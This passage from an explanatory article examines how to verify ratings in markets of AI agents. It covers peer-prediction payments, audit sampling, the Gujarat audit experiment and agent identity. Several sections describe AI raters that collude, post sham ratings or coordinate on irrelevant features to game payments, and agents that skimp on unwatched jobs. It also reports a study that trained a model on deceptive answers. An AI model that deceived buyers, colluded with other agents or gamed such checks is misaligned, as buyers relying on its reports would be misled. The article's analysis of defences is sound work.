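On Base, 770 ratings came with a claimed proof of payment, and 713 of them (92.6%) came from flagged raters. The share was the same among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that these claims are no sign of honesty, since the registry doesn't verify them.

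But their data show that many of these payments took place. For 669 of the 770 ratings, the proof contains a code that leads to a real transaction. Only 57 ratings came from raters that weren't flagged, so at least 612 of the ratings from flagged raters refer to a real payment. Some of these raters may be genuine customers whom the method wrongly flagged, or colluders may be moving real money to make their ratings look convincing.

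We can't tell from the blockchain which explanation is right. In 668 of the 669 cases, the money went into one shared escrow account, which holds customers' payments until providers finish their jobs. The deposits don't include a job number, and the escrow pays providers at addresses that don't match the wallets agents list in ERC-8004. If our buyer found such a payment behind a rating of agent 17, she couldn't tell whether agent 17 had received the money or done the work well.

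## Can reports be checked against each other without knowing the truth?

An outsider who can't see the work behind a rating can still compare the rating with others. In peer prediction, the marketplace pays each rater according to how its report relates to other raters' reports, without learning whether the work was good. If raters earn the most by reporting honestly, a buyer has some reason to trust ratings that nobody has checked.

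### Paying raters to agree

Suppose half of the 100 agents in the market do good work and half do bad work. A rater that examines an agent's work judges it correctly 80% of the time, and raters make mistakes independently. Agents 23 and 60 both rate agent 17, and the marketplace pays each 1 if their verdicts match and nothing if they differ.

If both are honest, they match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If agent 23 makes up a verdict instead, it will match only half the time, so it should be honest as long as agent 60 is. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium. But if both always say "good", they match every time, earn 1 each, and don't have to look at the work. This is also an equilibrium, since neither rater gains by leaving it, but it is uninformative because their ratings give no information about agent 17.

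Paying for matching reports can also discourage honesty even when everyone else is honest. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005), which introduced the peer-prediction method, gives the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one. If she is paid for agreeing with the next buyer, she will keep her complaint to herself.

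### Paying for a forecast

Miller and colleagues propose using each report to forecast another rater's report, and paying the first rater according to how accurate the forecast was. In their example, a product is equally likely to be high or low quality. Raters get a good impression of 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones. A rater that had a good impression should expect another rater to have a good one 71% of the time. After a bad impression, the figure is still 54%, so the rater would say "good" even then if the marketplace simply paid for matches.

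The marketplace knows these probabilities. If the rater reports "bad", the marketplace forecasts a 54% chance that the other rater will say "good", and if it reports "good", the forecast is 71%. The payment is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the other rater actually said. A rater that had a bad impression and reports it earns, on average,

0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69.

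If it says "good" instead, it earns

0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75.

An honest report now earns more, even though it is less likely to match. The logarithm is one of several proper scoring rules, which reward a forecaster most for stating its true beliefs. The marketplace can add a constant to make the payments positive, and multiply them to cover the effort of examining the work.

Raters who always say "good" still do better, since each then earns ln 0.71, or −0.34, while honest raters average −0.63. The marketplace also has to know the probabilities in advance. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings, but the estimates will be wrong if past raters were dishonest.

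### Subtracting agreement that takes no effort

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way to avoid rewarding raters who praise everything. In the simplest version, agents 23 and 60 again earn 1 if they agree about agent 17. The marketplace then takes agent 23's verdict on a second job and agent 60's verdict on a third, and deducts 1 if they match. Verdicts on unrelated jobs can match only by chance or habit, so the deduction cancels what raters could earn by agreeing without looking at the work.

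| What all raters do | Chance of matching on the same job | Chance of matching across jobs | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always say "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Report the opposite of what they see | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The marketplace can calculate this payment without knowing any probabilities. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays raters more than honest effort does, if raters are right more often than not and can't distinguish one job from another before examining it. Raters who all reverse their verdicts earn the same as honest ones, but Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this strategy unnatural and risky.

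If each rater says "good" a share h of the time, and r is the correlation between two raters' verdicts on the same job, the average payment is

2h(1 − h)r.

Honest raters in the example have a correlation of 0.36, which gives an average payment of 0.18. The payment shrinks as bad work becomes rarer. If 95% of agents did good work, honest raters' average payment would be only 0.034, so the marketplace would have to multiply its payments by about five to keep the same incentive.

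### Agreeing about the wrong thing

The formula rewards correlation between verdicts, whatever causes it. Suppose half the agents have names beginning with A to M, and all raters call those agents good and the others bad. Two raters then always agree when they rate the same agent, and agree half the time when they rate different agents. They each earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, almost three times as much as honest raters, without examining any work.

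Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem affects every payment method that uses only raters' reports and doesn't require the marketplace to know how honest verdicts are distributed. Under any such method, honesty is not the best equilibrium for all raters in some situations. If examining the work takes effort and observing the irrelevant feature takes none, then in some situations every rater would earn more by using the feature. In peer grading, where students mark each other's essays, the feature could be an essay's length or formatting.

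Raters don't all have to switch at once. If a share s of raters go by name and the rest are honest, an honest rater averages 0.18(1 − s) and one that goes by name averages 0.5s. Once s exceeds about 26%, going by name is more profitable, so every rater that cares only about payment has a reason to switch.

Agents might not think of using names, but a published score is an obvious alternative. Raters could call an agent good whenever its score is above the median and still earn the same 0.5. The new ratings would repeat the old ones, and agent 17 could stop doing careful work without affecting its record.

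Experiments with people have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully under peer prediction and one in which they coordinated on uninformative reports.

### Would AI raters meet the assumptions?

Dasgupta and Ghosh's method works best when raters judge many similar items, such as images that may contain adult content or students' answers to the same question. A market of AI agents mixes different jobs, such as translation, data cleaning and coding. If most translations are good and most code is bad, raters can base their ratings on the type of job, as they might on a name, instead of checking the work. The marketplace could compare ratings only within each type of job, but it would then have fewer ratings to compare.

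Many jobs also have only one customer, so nobody else can rate the same work. The marketplace could instead compare two customers' ratings of the same agent. Miller and colleagues warn that this is harder than comparing ratings of a product, because a seller can vary its quality over time. An agent could also work carefully for its regular partners and skimp on jobs for strangers. Both groups would rate it honestly, but a stranger whose complaint was compared with a partner's praise would lose money. In the live registry, most rated agents have a single rater, so there is no second customer's rating to compare.

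AI raters are also unlikely to make independent mistakes, and this payment rewards shared errors. Two raters whose verdicts have a correlation of 0.6 earn 0.3 each, so an agent could earn more by switching to the model that most other raters use. Copying another rater's opinion pays for the same reason. But honest raters that use stern judging privately agree only half the time and earn nothing.

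Finally, raters have to care more about the payments than about anything else they could gain. An AI agent trained or instructed to maximise its earnings may respond to the payments, but it may also earn money from the agent it rates. In the earlier example, a partner of agent 17 gained 3 if its praise persuaded a buyer to hire agent 17 for careless work. A rater that sees bad work earns an average of 0.18 if it reports this and loses an average of 0.18 if it says "good", so lying costs it only 0.36. Miller and colleagues show that a marketplace can outweigh an outside interest by scaling up the payments. Here it would have to multiply them by more than eight, and an honest rating would then earn about 1.5 on average, a quarter of the price of the job. The marketplace would also have to know how large raters' outside interests were.

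### Payments that resist collusion

Jurca and Faltings aim to make collusion unprofitable. A marketplace could do this by comparing each rating with three others and paying nothing when those three are unanimous. Suppose each rater says "good" or "bad" and earns 1 if exactly two of the three others agree with it. With the same 80% accuracy as before, honest raters average 0.33, while raters who all say "good" every time earn nothing.

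This protection requires four raters for every job, but it doesn't increase the marketplace's average bill. Honest raters receive a payment about half as often as under simple matching, so each payment has to be about twice as large to give the same incentive.

A smaller group might still profit by always saying "good" while everyone else is honest. Under the three-rater rule, the group's members earn less than they would by being honest until they make up about 35% of a large market. Between 35% and 59%, they earn up to 4% more, and above 59% they earn less again. These figures leave out the effort colluders save by not examining work, which would make smaller groups profitable too.

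A more serious weakness of the three-rater rule is that if everyone tosses a coin, each rater averages 0.375, more than honest raters earn. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that payments can eliminate blind agreement if raters never randomise and the marketplace knows all the relevant probabilities. According to Gao and colleagues, the method Jurca and Faltings published in 2009 also requires the marketplace to know in advance how often raters form each opinion.

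Large groups can defeat any payment based only on the reports about one agent. Suppose agent 17 does bad work, 75 of its 100 raters call it good regardless, and the other 25 are honest but wrong 20% of the time. On average, five of the honest raters will call agent 17 good by mistake, so it will get 80 good reports. A good agent with 100 honest raters would get the same number on average.

Miller and colleagues suggest choosing which raters to compare at random, after all have reported, so that colluders can't arrange to be compared with each other. They also suggest having raters fund each other's payments, so that the raters couldn't all gain by colluding. They leave open whether some raters could gain at the expense of the rest, which is possible under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment. If 40% of raters go by name, they average 0.20 each, while honest raters average 0.11. If the marketplace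 recovers the money by charging every rater 0.145, the honest raters lose 0.037 per rating and the colluders gain 0.055.

### Adding some checked jobs

A marketplace that can check a few jobs itself can use them to support peer prediction. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that even a small chance of being compared with a trusted, truthful rater rules out equilibria in which everyone reports at random. The marketplace doesn't need to know which raters are trustworthy. But if only one comparison in 20 is with a trusted rater, a lone rater that starts making an effort gains only a twentieth of the usual 0.18, so payments would have to be 20 times larger to make the same effort worthwhile.

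Dasgupta and Ghosh considered random checks alone too wasteful. Gao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by comparing two systems. In both, the marketplace checks each rating with probability p and, if it checks, rewards the rater for agreeing with the trusted verdict. The hybrid system pays for unchecked ratings by peer prediction, while the plain system pays a fixed amount for them, whatever the rater said.

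To see how much checking each system needs, suppose trusted verdicts are always right and examining a job costs a rater 0.03. For checked jobs, the marketplace uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula with the trusted verdict in place of the second rater's. An honest rater then averages 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on a checked job, and one that goes by name averages zero. In the plain system, if the marketplace checks a share p of ratings, a rater does best to be honest, whatever the others do, when 0.3p is greater than 0.03. The marketplace must therefore check just over 10% of ratings.

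In the hybrid system, raters who all go by name still earn 0.5 on every unchecked job. Honesty is better for them as a group only if

0.3p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.03 > 0.5(1 − p),

which requires checking more than 56% of ratings. Adding peer prediction has therefore made the marketplace check over five times as many.

Gao and colleagues prove that the plain system never needs more checking than the hybrid if two conditions hold. When effort is free and nobody checks anything, raters must be able to coordinate on their best effortless strategy, and doing so must reward them at least as well as honesty does. All twelve published methods they tested meet these conditions when raters can see, without effort, an evenly distributed feature such as a name, although for five of them the proof also requires a symmetric scoring rule. They had earlier used a plain system for peer grading in a large class,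 and report that it worked well over three years.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) that the result depends on restrictive assumptions. Gao and colleagues fix the size of the reward for a checked job, but in the example above, rewards ten times as large would reduce the share of jobs that need checking from 10% to 1%. They also add up payments job by job, whereas a marketplace could rank raters by their total scores and pay the highest-ranked most. And they assume that all raters who make no effort see the same irrelevant feature. If lazy raters make unrelated guesses, they rarely agree, and peer prediction can detect their lack of effort.

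Xu and colleagues simulated this more favourable case. Each of 50 raters judged 50 of 500 tasks, with five raters per task, and raters who outscored more rivals earned more. The researchers compared each scoring method with the share of tasks a marketplace would have to check to motivate the same effort for the same money. When raters made 60% of full effort, simple matching did better than checking 60% of tasks. A method that extends Dasgupta and Ghosh's did slightly worse than checking 50%.

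Simple matching did better because the simulated raters always reported what they saw. They could be lazy, but they couldn't agree to say "good" every time. The result is encouraging for a market where the only problem is laziness, but AI raters may also have reasons to lie.

### Peer prediction with language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer prediction to score language models' answers to questions. A small model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after being given a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. An answer scores well if it helps the expert predict other participants' answers, so the expert doesn't need to be given the correct answer.

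The researchers drew on 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly.

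In a separate test, models acting as direct judges did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive participants 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it became more reliable with more participants. On about 37,000 questions, peer prediction took 20 to 80 hours of graphics processor time, compared with 10 to 30 for direct judging.

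These results suggest that a marketplace could score raters that are more capable than any model it trusts. But in the training experiment, only one of the four participants that supplied answers was told to deceive, so the expert mostly compared answers with honest ones. The questions also had correct answers that several participants could know, whereas the customer may be the only one who has seen a private translation. Qiu and colleagues state that their theorems cover a participant that deceives alone, but not participants that collude.

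### What an auditor can infer from agreement

Even if the marketplace pays nothing for ratings, an auditor can compare them in the same way, and she will learn more from disagreement than from agreement. If two raters apply the same rule to the same job and give opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong. So if they disagree on 32% of jobs, their error rates add up to at least 32%, and at least one rater is wrong on 16% of jobs or more. Agreement doesn't establish a minimum error rate, because both raters can make the same mistakes.

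An auditor could estimate raters' accuracy from how often they agree if she knew that they made mistakes independently. With equal numbers of good and bad agents, a correlation of 0.36 between two raters' verdicts would mean that each rater is right 80% of the time.

But raters in another market could ignore the work and call an agent good if its name begins with A to M, except that each rater independently gives the opposite verdict 20% of the time. These raters would also match on 68% of jobs and earn 0.18 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment. However many raters there are, their ratings would follow exactly the same statistical pattern as honest ones but be right only half the time.

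The auditor could test whether ratings depend on names, but she would have to think to check names and every other feature raters might be using. If she instead inspected 20 jobs herself, she would expect an honest rater to have rated 16 correctly and a rater that goes by name to have rated ten correctly.

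## How much direct checking does an outsider need?

An auditor who inspects 20 jobs can expose a rater that never looks at the work. Rare lies take more checks to find. The number of checks needed to deter raters from lying also depends on what a liar stands to lose.

### Finding a false rating

Suppose the 100 agents in the market have 50 ratings each, and 1% of these 5,000 ratings are false, meaning that they misdescribe the work or refer to a job that never took place. Company auditors handle such problems by audit sampling. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the US board that oversees them, defines this as testing only some of the items in a group in order to evaluate the whole. If our auditor picks n ratings at random and inspects the work behind each, she finds at least one false rating with probability

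1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>.

If 1% of ratings are false, an outsider needs 299 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. She would need 59 if 5% were false, and 29 if 10% were. As a rule of thumb, she needs 3 divided by the share of false ratings. The size of the market hardly matters. When 1% of ratings are false, 290 checks are enough for 5,000 ratings and 299 for five million. If 299 random checks find nothing, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of ratings are false.

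Auditing a single agent means checking a larger share of the ratings. If only one of agent 17's 50 ratings is false, the auditor has to check 48 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. But large frauds are a greater danger to buyers, and they are easy to find. When agent 17 colluded with nine others, 180 of its 220 ratings came from sham orders. An auditor who checked two of the 220 at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one sham.

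These figures assume that the auditor recognises a false rating when she checks it. Older PCAOB guidance treats failing to recognise one as a separate risk, which remains even if an auditor examines every item. If our auditor notices only half of the bad translations she reads, she needs about 600 checks instead of 299.

An outsider could find more false ratings by checking suspicious ones first, such as those from raters that share a funder. But she also needs some random checks to estimate how common false ratings are in the rest of the market.

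### Deterring lies

Suppose a rater gains g from a lie, and keeps it even if the auditor later catches the lie. The auditor checks each rating with probability p, and a rater she catches loses L. Lying then costs more than it brings in, on average, if pL > g, or

p > g/L.

Unlike the incentives in peer prediction, this condition doesn't depend on what other raters report.

In an earlier example, a partner of agent 17 gained 3 by praising its careless work. If the partner would lose a deposit of 30 when caught, the auditor must check more than 10% of ratings to deter this lie. With a deposit of 300, checking just over 1% is enough. The 290 checks above cover 5.8% of the market's ratings, so they would deter the lie if the deposit were more than about 52.

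If a rater can replace its identity for less than a cent and has nothing else at stake, L is close to zero. Even checking every rating wouldn't deter it from lying, although the auditor could still delete the false ratings. The rater needs something to lose, such as a deposit, a pending payment, or a long record that brings it work.

Large penalties make rare checks effective, but they can hurt honest raters if the auditor makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly marks as false 5% of the honest ratings she checks. With a penalty of L = 300 and a checking probability of p = 1%, the rater loses 300 on one honest rating in 2,000, an average of 0.15 per rating. With L = 30 and p = 10%, the average is the same, but the losses are smaller and more frequent. Either way, some honest raters may decide to stop rating.

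Repeated lies are easier to deter than single ones. If the auditor checks 2% of ratings, she has a 97% chance of checking at least one of the colluders' 180 sham ratings. The group has little to gain if one discovery cancels all of its ratings. A rater that tells one well-placed lie has a 98% chance of escaping detection.

### Who controls the list of jobs?

All these calculations assume that the auditor samples from a complete list of jobs. Australia's AUASB auditing standard requires auditors to give every unit in the population a chance of selection. The hypocritical agent described earlier had a record that looked sound because most of its bad jobs were missing from it. Similarly, under the PCAOB guidance, auditors cannot rely on confirming the debts in a company's books to reveal debts that are missing from them. If the rated agents control the list, they can hide bad jobs by leaving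 them off, however many listed jobs the auditor checks.

To test whether a list of jobs is complete, an outsider has to compare it with something else. She can take a set of payments and look for the matching jobs. The marketplace can help by numbering every order when the customer places it, before anyone knows how the work will turn out, so that a deleted job leaves a gap in the numbers. She can also place orders herself and check whether they appear with her ratings. Complaints are a more useful test than praise, because an operator that hides bad news would leave praise alone. If the operator deletes half of all complaints, there is a 97% chance that it will delete at least one of her first five.

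*AgentReputation* notes that the operator of a log can delete entries selectively even if every entry is signed. The design therefore stores cryptographic fingerprints of the evidence on a blockchain that no participant controls. These fingerprints can reveal later deletions, but not a job that nobody entered.

A marketplace that handles payments has a list of jobs that includes unrated ones. These matter because buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one, according to *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024), which cites Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis for the finding. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Nosko and Tadelis used eBay's internal data to divide each seller's positive ratings by all its sales, rated or not. In an experiment, eBay showed some buyers search results that favoured sellers who did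 well on this measure, and those buyers were more likely to return and buy again.

Suppose agents 17 and 23 each have 48 good ratings out of 50, for a published score of 96%, but agent 17 has done 120 jobs and agent 23 has done 60. Nosko and Tadelis's measure divides good ratings by all jobs, which gives agent 17 a score of 40% and agent 23 a score of 80%. Agent 17's customers may have been unhappy, or they may be programs that rarely rate anyone. Hui and colleagues point out that platform data don't record what buyers experienced, so the data can't show which explanation is right. The auditor can find out by using some of her checks on agent 17's 70 unrated jobs.

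### What each kind of evidence proves

Once the auditor has picked a job, she needs evidence of what happened. The table compares five kinds.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment record | Money moved between two accounts | What the payment was for, whether the recipient sent it back, and whether the work was good |
| Receipt signed by both parties | The holders of two keys agreed on a description of the job | Whether one owner holds both keys, or two owners are colluding |
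| Hardware attestation | A particular program ran on a protected chip | Whether the program's inputs were true and its output useful |
| Re-execution of the task | The reported result follows from the inputs | Whether the inputs came from a real customer |
| Test purchase | What the agent delivered to the auditor | How it treats other customers |

Most ratings in the ERC-8004 registry lack even the first kind.

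A receipt is most useful if both parties sign it when the customer places the order. Either of them can prove later that the job existed, so the job can disappear from the record only if neither reports it.

In hardware attestation, a processor runs a program in a protected area and signs a statement identifying the program. Xiong and colleagues list this among the methods planned for ERC-8004's Validation Registry, alongside re-execution by validators who risk a deposit and cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an output. If agent 17 claims that its code passed 500 tests, an attestation can show that the test program ran and what it returned, but the tests may still have been too easy.

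Re-execution suits jobs with repeatable results, such as those 500 tests. Two careful translators will produce different texts, so an auditor who orders a second translation has to judge the quality of the first instead of looking for a match. Repeating a job can also cost about as much as doing it the first time.

A test purchase shows what an agent delivers to customers like the test buyer. If agent 17 skimps on one order in five, 14 test orders have a 95% chance of including a bad one. Test orders are less useful if the agent can recognise them.

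### What happened when Gujarat changed its auditors' incentives

An auditor may have her own reasons to lie, especially if agent 17 chooses and pays her. The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem with its pollution audits. From 1996, it required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor and submit her report each year. Auditors visited in three seasons to measure air and water pollution. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. The state could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, but its regulator found the reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review.

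Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a new system with the regulator over two years. They randomly placed 233 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work.
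- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate, but these back-checks came unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

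Near the end, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The table compares the two systems. "Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
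| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to plants under the old system, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks.

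Plants responded to more accurate reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because the dirtiest plants discharged cleaner water. The estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator usually threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities when readings exceeded ten times the limit, but rarely did so for readings less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants seem to have cut pollution mainly where an accurate report would have put them at risk of these penalties.

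Missing reports mattered here too. In any one year, about 30% of plants filed no audit report. For their final survey, the researchers tried to measure pollution at every plant, including those that had not filed. When they looked only at plants that had filed, the improvement was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They infer that the dirtiest plants under the old system tended not to file, so an outsider who relied on filed reports would have missed much of the benefit.

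According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator began randomly assigning auditors to plants across the state in 2015. It uses software to make the matches, so neither auditors nor officials can choose them.

A marketplace for agents could copy the system by assigning checkers at random, paying them from a fee on every trade, and having others repeat some of their checks. *AgentReputation* also recommends random assignment, because agents and verifiers might otherwise arrange false approvals. But the experiment doesn't show that 20% is the right rate for agents. Back-checkers in Gujarat could also use the same equipment as the auditors at the same chimney, whereas two honest checkers can disagree about a translation, and paying for accuracy works less well when such disagreements are common.

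### Designs that ask for evidence with each rating

Auditors need fewer costly inspections if ratings come with usable evidence. Three designs from 2026 each grade this evidence differently.

In *AgentReputation*, the customer specifies how verifiers will check the work, and the record stores the method and its strength along with the result. Automated analysis of code counts for less than running tests, which counts for less than review by experts who try to break the code. In the paper's example, one agent has succeeded in 92% of 500 debugging jobs checked by automated tests, and another has succeeded in 85% of 30 security audits checked by experts. The second agent gets the next security audit despite its lower success rate. *AgentReputation* proposes this design but reports no experiment, and it leaves open how to measure the strength of a check.

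*AgentStripes* (2026), which grades the capabilities of AI agents, rates quality separately from the strength of the evidence for it. A strong safeguard that appears only in an agent's documentation gets the top quality rating of 3, but an evidence level of only E1. If judges find the safeguard in the code, the level rises to E2, and higher levels depend on running the agent. The source of the evidence determines the level, so judges don't choose it. A buyer who sees "96% good, from descriptions only" would know to ask for more evidence.

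Chard, Ellerm and colleagues built Cairn, the reputation system described in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), and put it online. Agents rate tools, data sources and other agents from 0 to 1, and can attach measurements and a written explanation. The rater also decides how much weight its rating deserves, with 1 for direct use and 0.5 for inspection alone, so a dishonest rater can falsely claim direct use.

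Cairn limits the effect of each rating. Let n be the total weight of an agent's ratings, after older ones have faded, and G the total of each rating multiplied by its weight. The score is

cμ + (1 − c)/2, where μ = (1 + G)/(2 + n) and c = n/(n + 3).

An agent without ratings scores 0.5, and one rating of 0 at full weight lowers this only to 0.458. But by this formula, a group that submits 22 false ratings of 1 together raises a new agent's score above 0.9.

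Chard and colleagues first tested the scoring in simulations, where honest raters always knew whether an answer was right. Scores matched the true accuracy of unreliable agents to within 0.017 on average. Collusion and slander did little harm while the liars were a minority, but the scores failed abruptly as liars approached half of all raters.

Detection also depended on how agents chose partners. When they chose at random, the system caught practically all agents that gave wrong answers, scoring 1.00 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. When agents dealt only with partners above a minimum reputation score, the detection measure fell to 0.07, because nobody used the suspect agents and so no new evidence about them arrived. An auditor's random checks should therefore include agents that few customers hire.

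Chard and colleagues had a language model score three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. The scores had almost no relation to the upvotes the agents received (a correlation of 0.03). A second model re-rated 3,306 comments and largely agreed with the first (0.85), but models can share mistakes, and the researchers didn't compare the scores with independently checked conduct. The test shows that a model can rate comments consistently on something other than popularity, but not whether an agent will do a paid job well.

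The researchers also tested searches on 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources in Cairn's own records. When they searched for a task, the tool or source an agent had used for it appeared in the first five results 65% of the time. The rate fell to 34% for tools and sources with mostly bad ratings. Complaints resemble a description of the task less than success stories do, so a buyer who searches this way may never see the warnings.

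### Money, confidentiality and delay

If every job costs 6 units and each check costs as much as a job, 290 checks cost 1,740 units. Spread over 5,000 jobs, that is about 0.35 units per job, or 6% of the price. If each check needs an expert who charges 60 units, the expense rises to about 3.5 units per job, more than half the price. A buyer who needs one translation would not pay 84 units for 14 test orders, so buyers have to share the expense through the marketplace. Human checks make even less sense for the smallest trades, and half of the x402 payments that Ramji and colleagues studied were for a cent or less.

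Checking can still pay for itself where bad work does a lot of harm. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new audit system cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on reducing pollution, and brought benefits of $7,300.

Confidential work is harder to check, whatever the auditor's budget. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers companies developing the most advanced AI models, argues that publishing more information is not enough because many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential. It proposes giving outside auditors secure access to those details instead. A marketplace could give auditors the same kind of access to private translations. If it let customers or agents exclude confidential jobs from the audit, the list of jobs would again be incomplete, and an agent could skimp on the excluded jobs without risk.

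Zero-knowledge proofs might let auditors check some claims without this access. CCTI, a British research centre announced in November 2026, is working on similar proofs for businesses whose agents have never dealt with each other. It considers human auditors too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale, but presents the cryptographic alternative as a hypothesis. *AgentReputation* notes that zero-knowledge proofs need extra computing, and that adding random noise to data, another way to protect privacy, weakens verification.

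Slow checks let bad work continue. Half of the back-checks in Gujarat took place more than ten days after the audit visit. An agent that does 50 jobs a day would finish 500 more in ten days. The marketplace could hold the agent's payments until the checks are done, which would also give the agent more to lose. But at 6 units per job, an honest agent would be waiting for 3,000 units. Ratings in Cairn lose half their weight every three days, so after ten days the rating under review would have a tenth of its weight left. Automated tests can finish before the marketplace releases a payment, but they work only for jobs whose quality a program can measure.

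## Does a true rating still describe an agent that can be changed or replaced?

Suppose agent 17 has 200 ratings, all good, and an auditor confirms every one. Its owner then switches it to a cheaper language model. The name, payment address and record stay the same, but the buyer's translation will come from a system that did none of the rated work.

### What a rating is attached to

Hu and colleagues argue that agents of this kind are not suited to reputation at all. An agent built on a language model combines the model with a prompt (its standing instructions), tools and stored memories, and its operator can replace any of these separately. Ratings attach to an identifier, such as a registered name or wallet address, but the agent's conduct depends on these components.

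An operator can exploit this gap by changing an agent's configuration and keeping its name, as agent 17's owner did, or by dropping a badly rated name and registering another. Someone else can train a copy on a trusted agent's answers, alter the copy, and win business because it resembles the original. Owners can also transfer ERC-8004 identities to someone else.

Sometimes an agent changes without anyone intending it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports on agents whose assigned identity was no longer in their system prompt. They resumed conversations normally but described themselves as the underlying model, "Claude, an AI assistant". Even 15 turns of earlier conversation did not preserve the assigned identity. The experiments covered one model family in one deployment.

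Hu and colleagues list eight conditions that reputation needs. The agent must keep one identity, behave consistently over time and deal with the same market repeatedly. The agent and the market must both retain information about what happened, and the agent's conduct must be visible to others. Losing its reputation must hurt the agent, a new identity must be hard to obtain, and others must learn from seeing the agent punished. People roughly meet these conditions because each has one lasting body. Hu and colleagues accept that reputation worked in RepuNet, where identities and configurations were stable, but they don't expect an open market to provide that stability.

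*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) instead defines an agent by its identity, memory and code, which can survive a change of model or server. An owner whose assistant keeps its memories and unfinished tasks may reasonably call it the same assistant. But the buyer wants to know whether the next translation will be as good as the last 200, and retained memories don't settle that. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) points out that an agent can correctly recite the ranking of its values and then act against it.

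### Does a penalty have to hurt the agent?

The most contested condition is that the agent must experience a bad reputation as harmful. In people, exclusion activates a brain region that also responds to physical pain. Hu and colleagues argue that punishment cannot teach a language model anything lasting, because its weights stay fixed while it is in use. If the operator writes into the model's context that it has been punished, the model may express regret, but it loses the lesson when the operator clears the context.

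Ratings can still change an agent's conduct by affecting its operator. Suppose agent 17's operator charges 6 for a job, spends 2 of that on computing, and can save the 2 by skimping. If buyers need 100 jobs to notice, skimping gains the operator 200. An honest job earns a profit of 4, so the operator does worse overall if it then loses more than 50 jobs because of bad ratings. This reasoning holds whether or not the agent feels anything, as long as the operator wants money and cannot quickly replace the lost business.

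Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, go further and argue that penalties can work on agents directly, whether or not they are conscious. An agent that pursues a goal will avoid conduct if it knows the penalty would set that goal back more than the conduct would advance it. But the penalty has to affect whatever has the goal. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always takes the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. Shutting down one copy of an agent may be just as useless if other copies continue to pursue the same goal.

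Experiments give this view some support. Gossip made the reasoning models in ALIGN far more helpful, although their weights didn't change between games.

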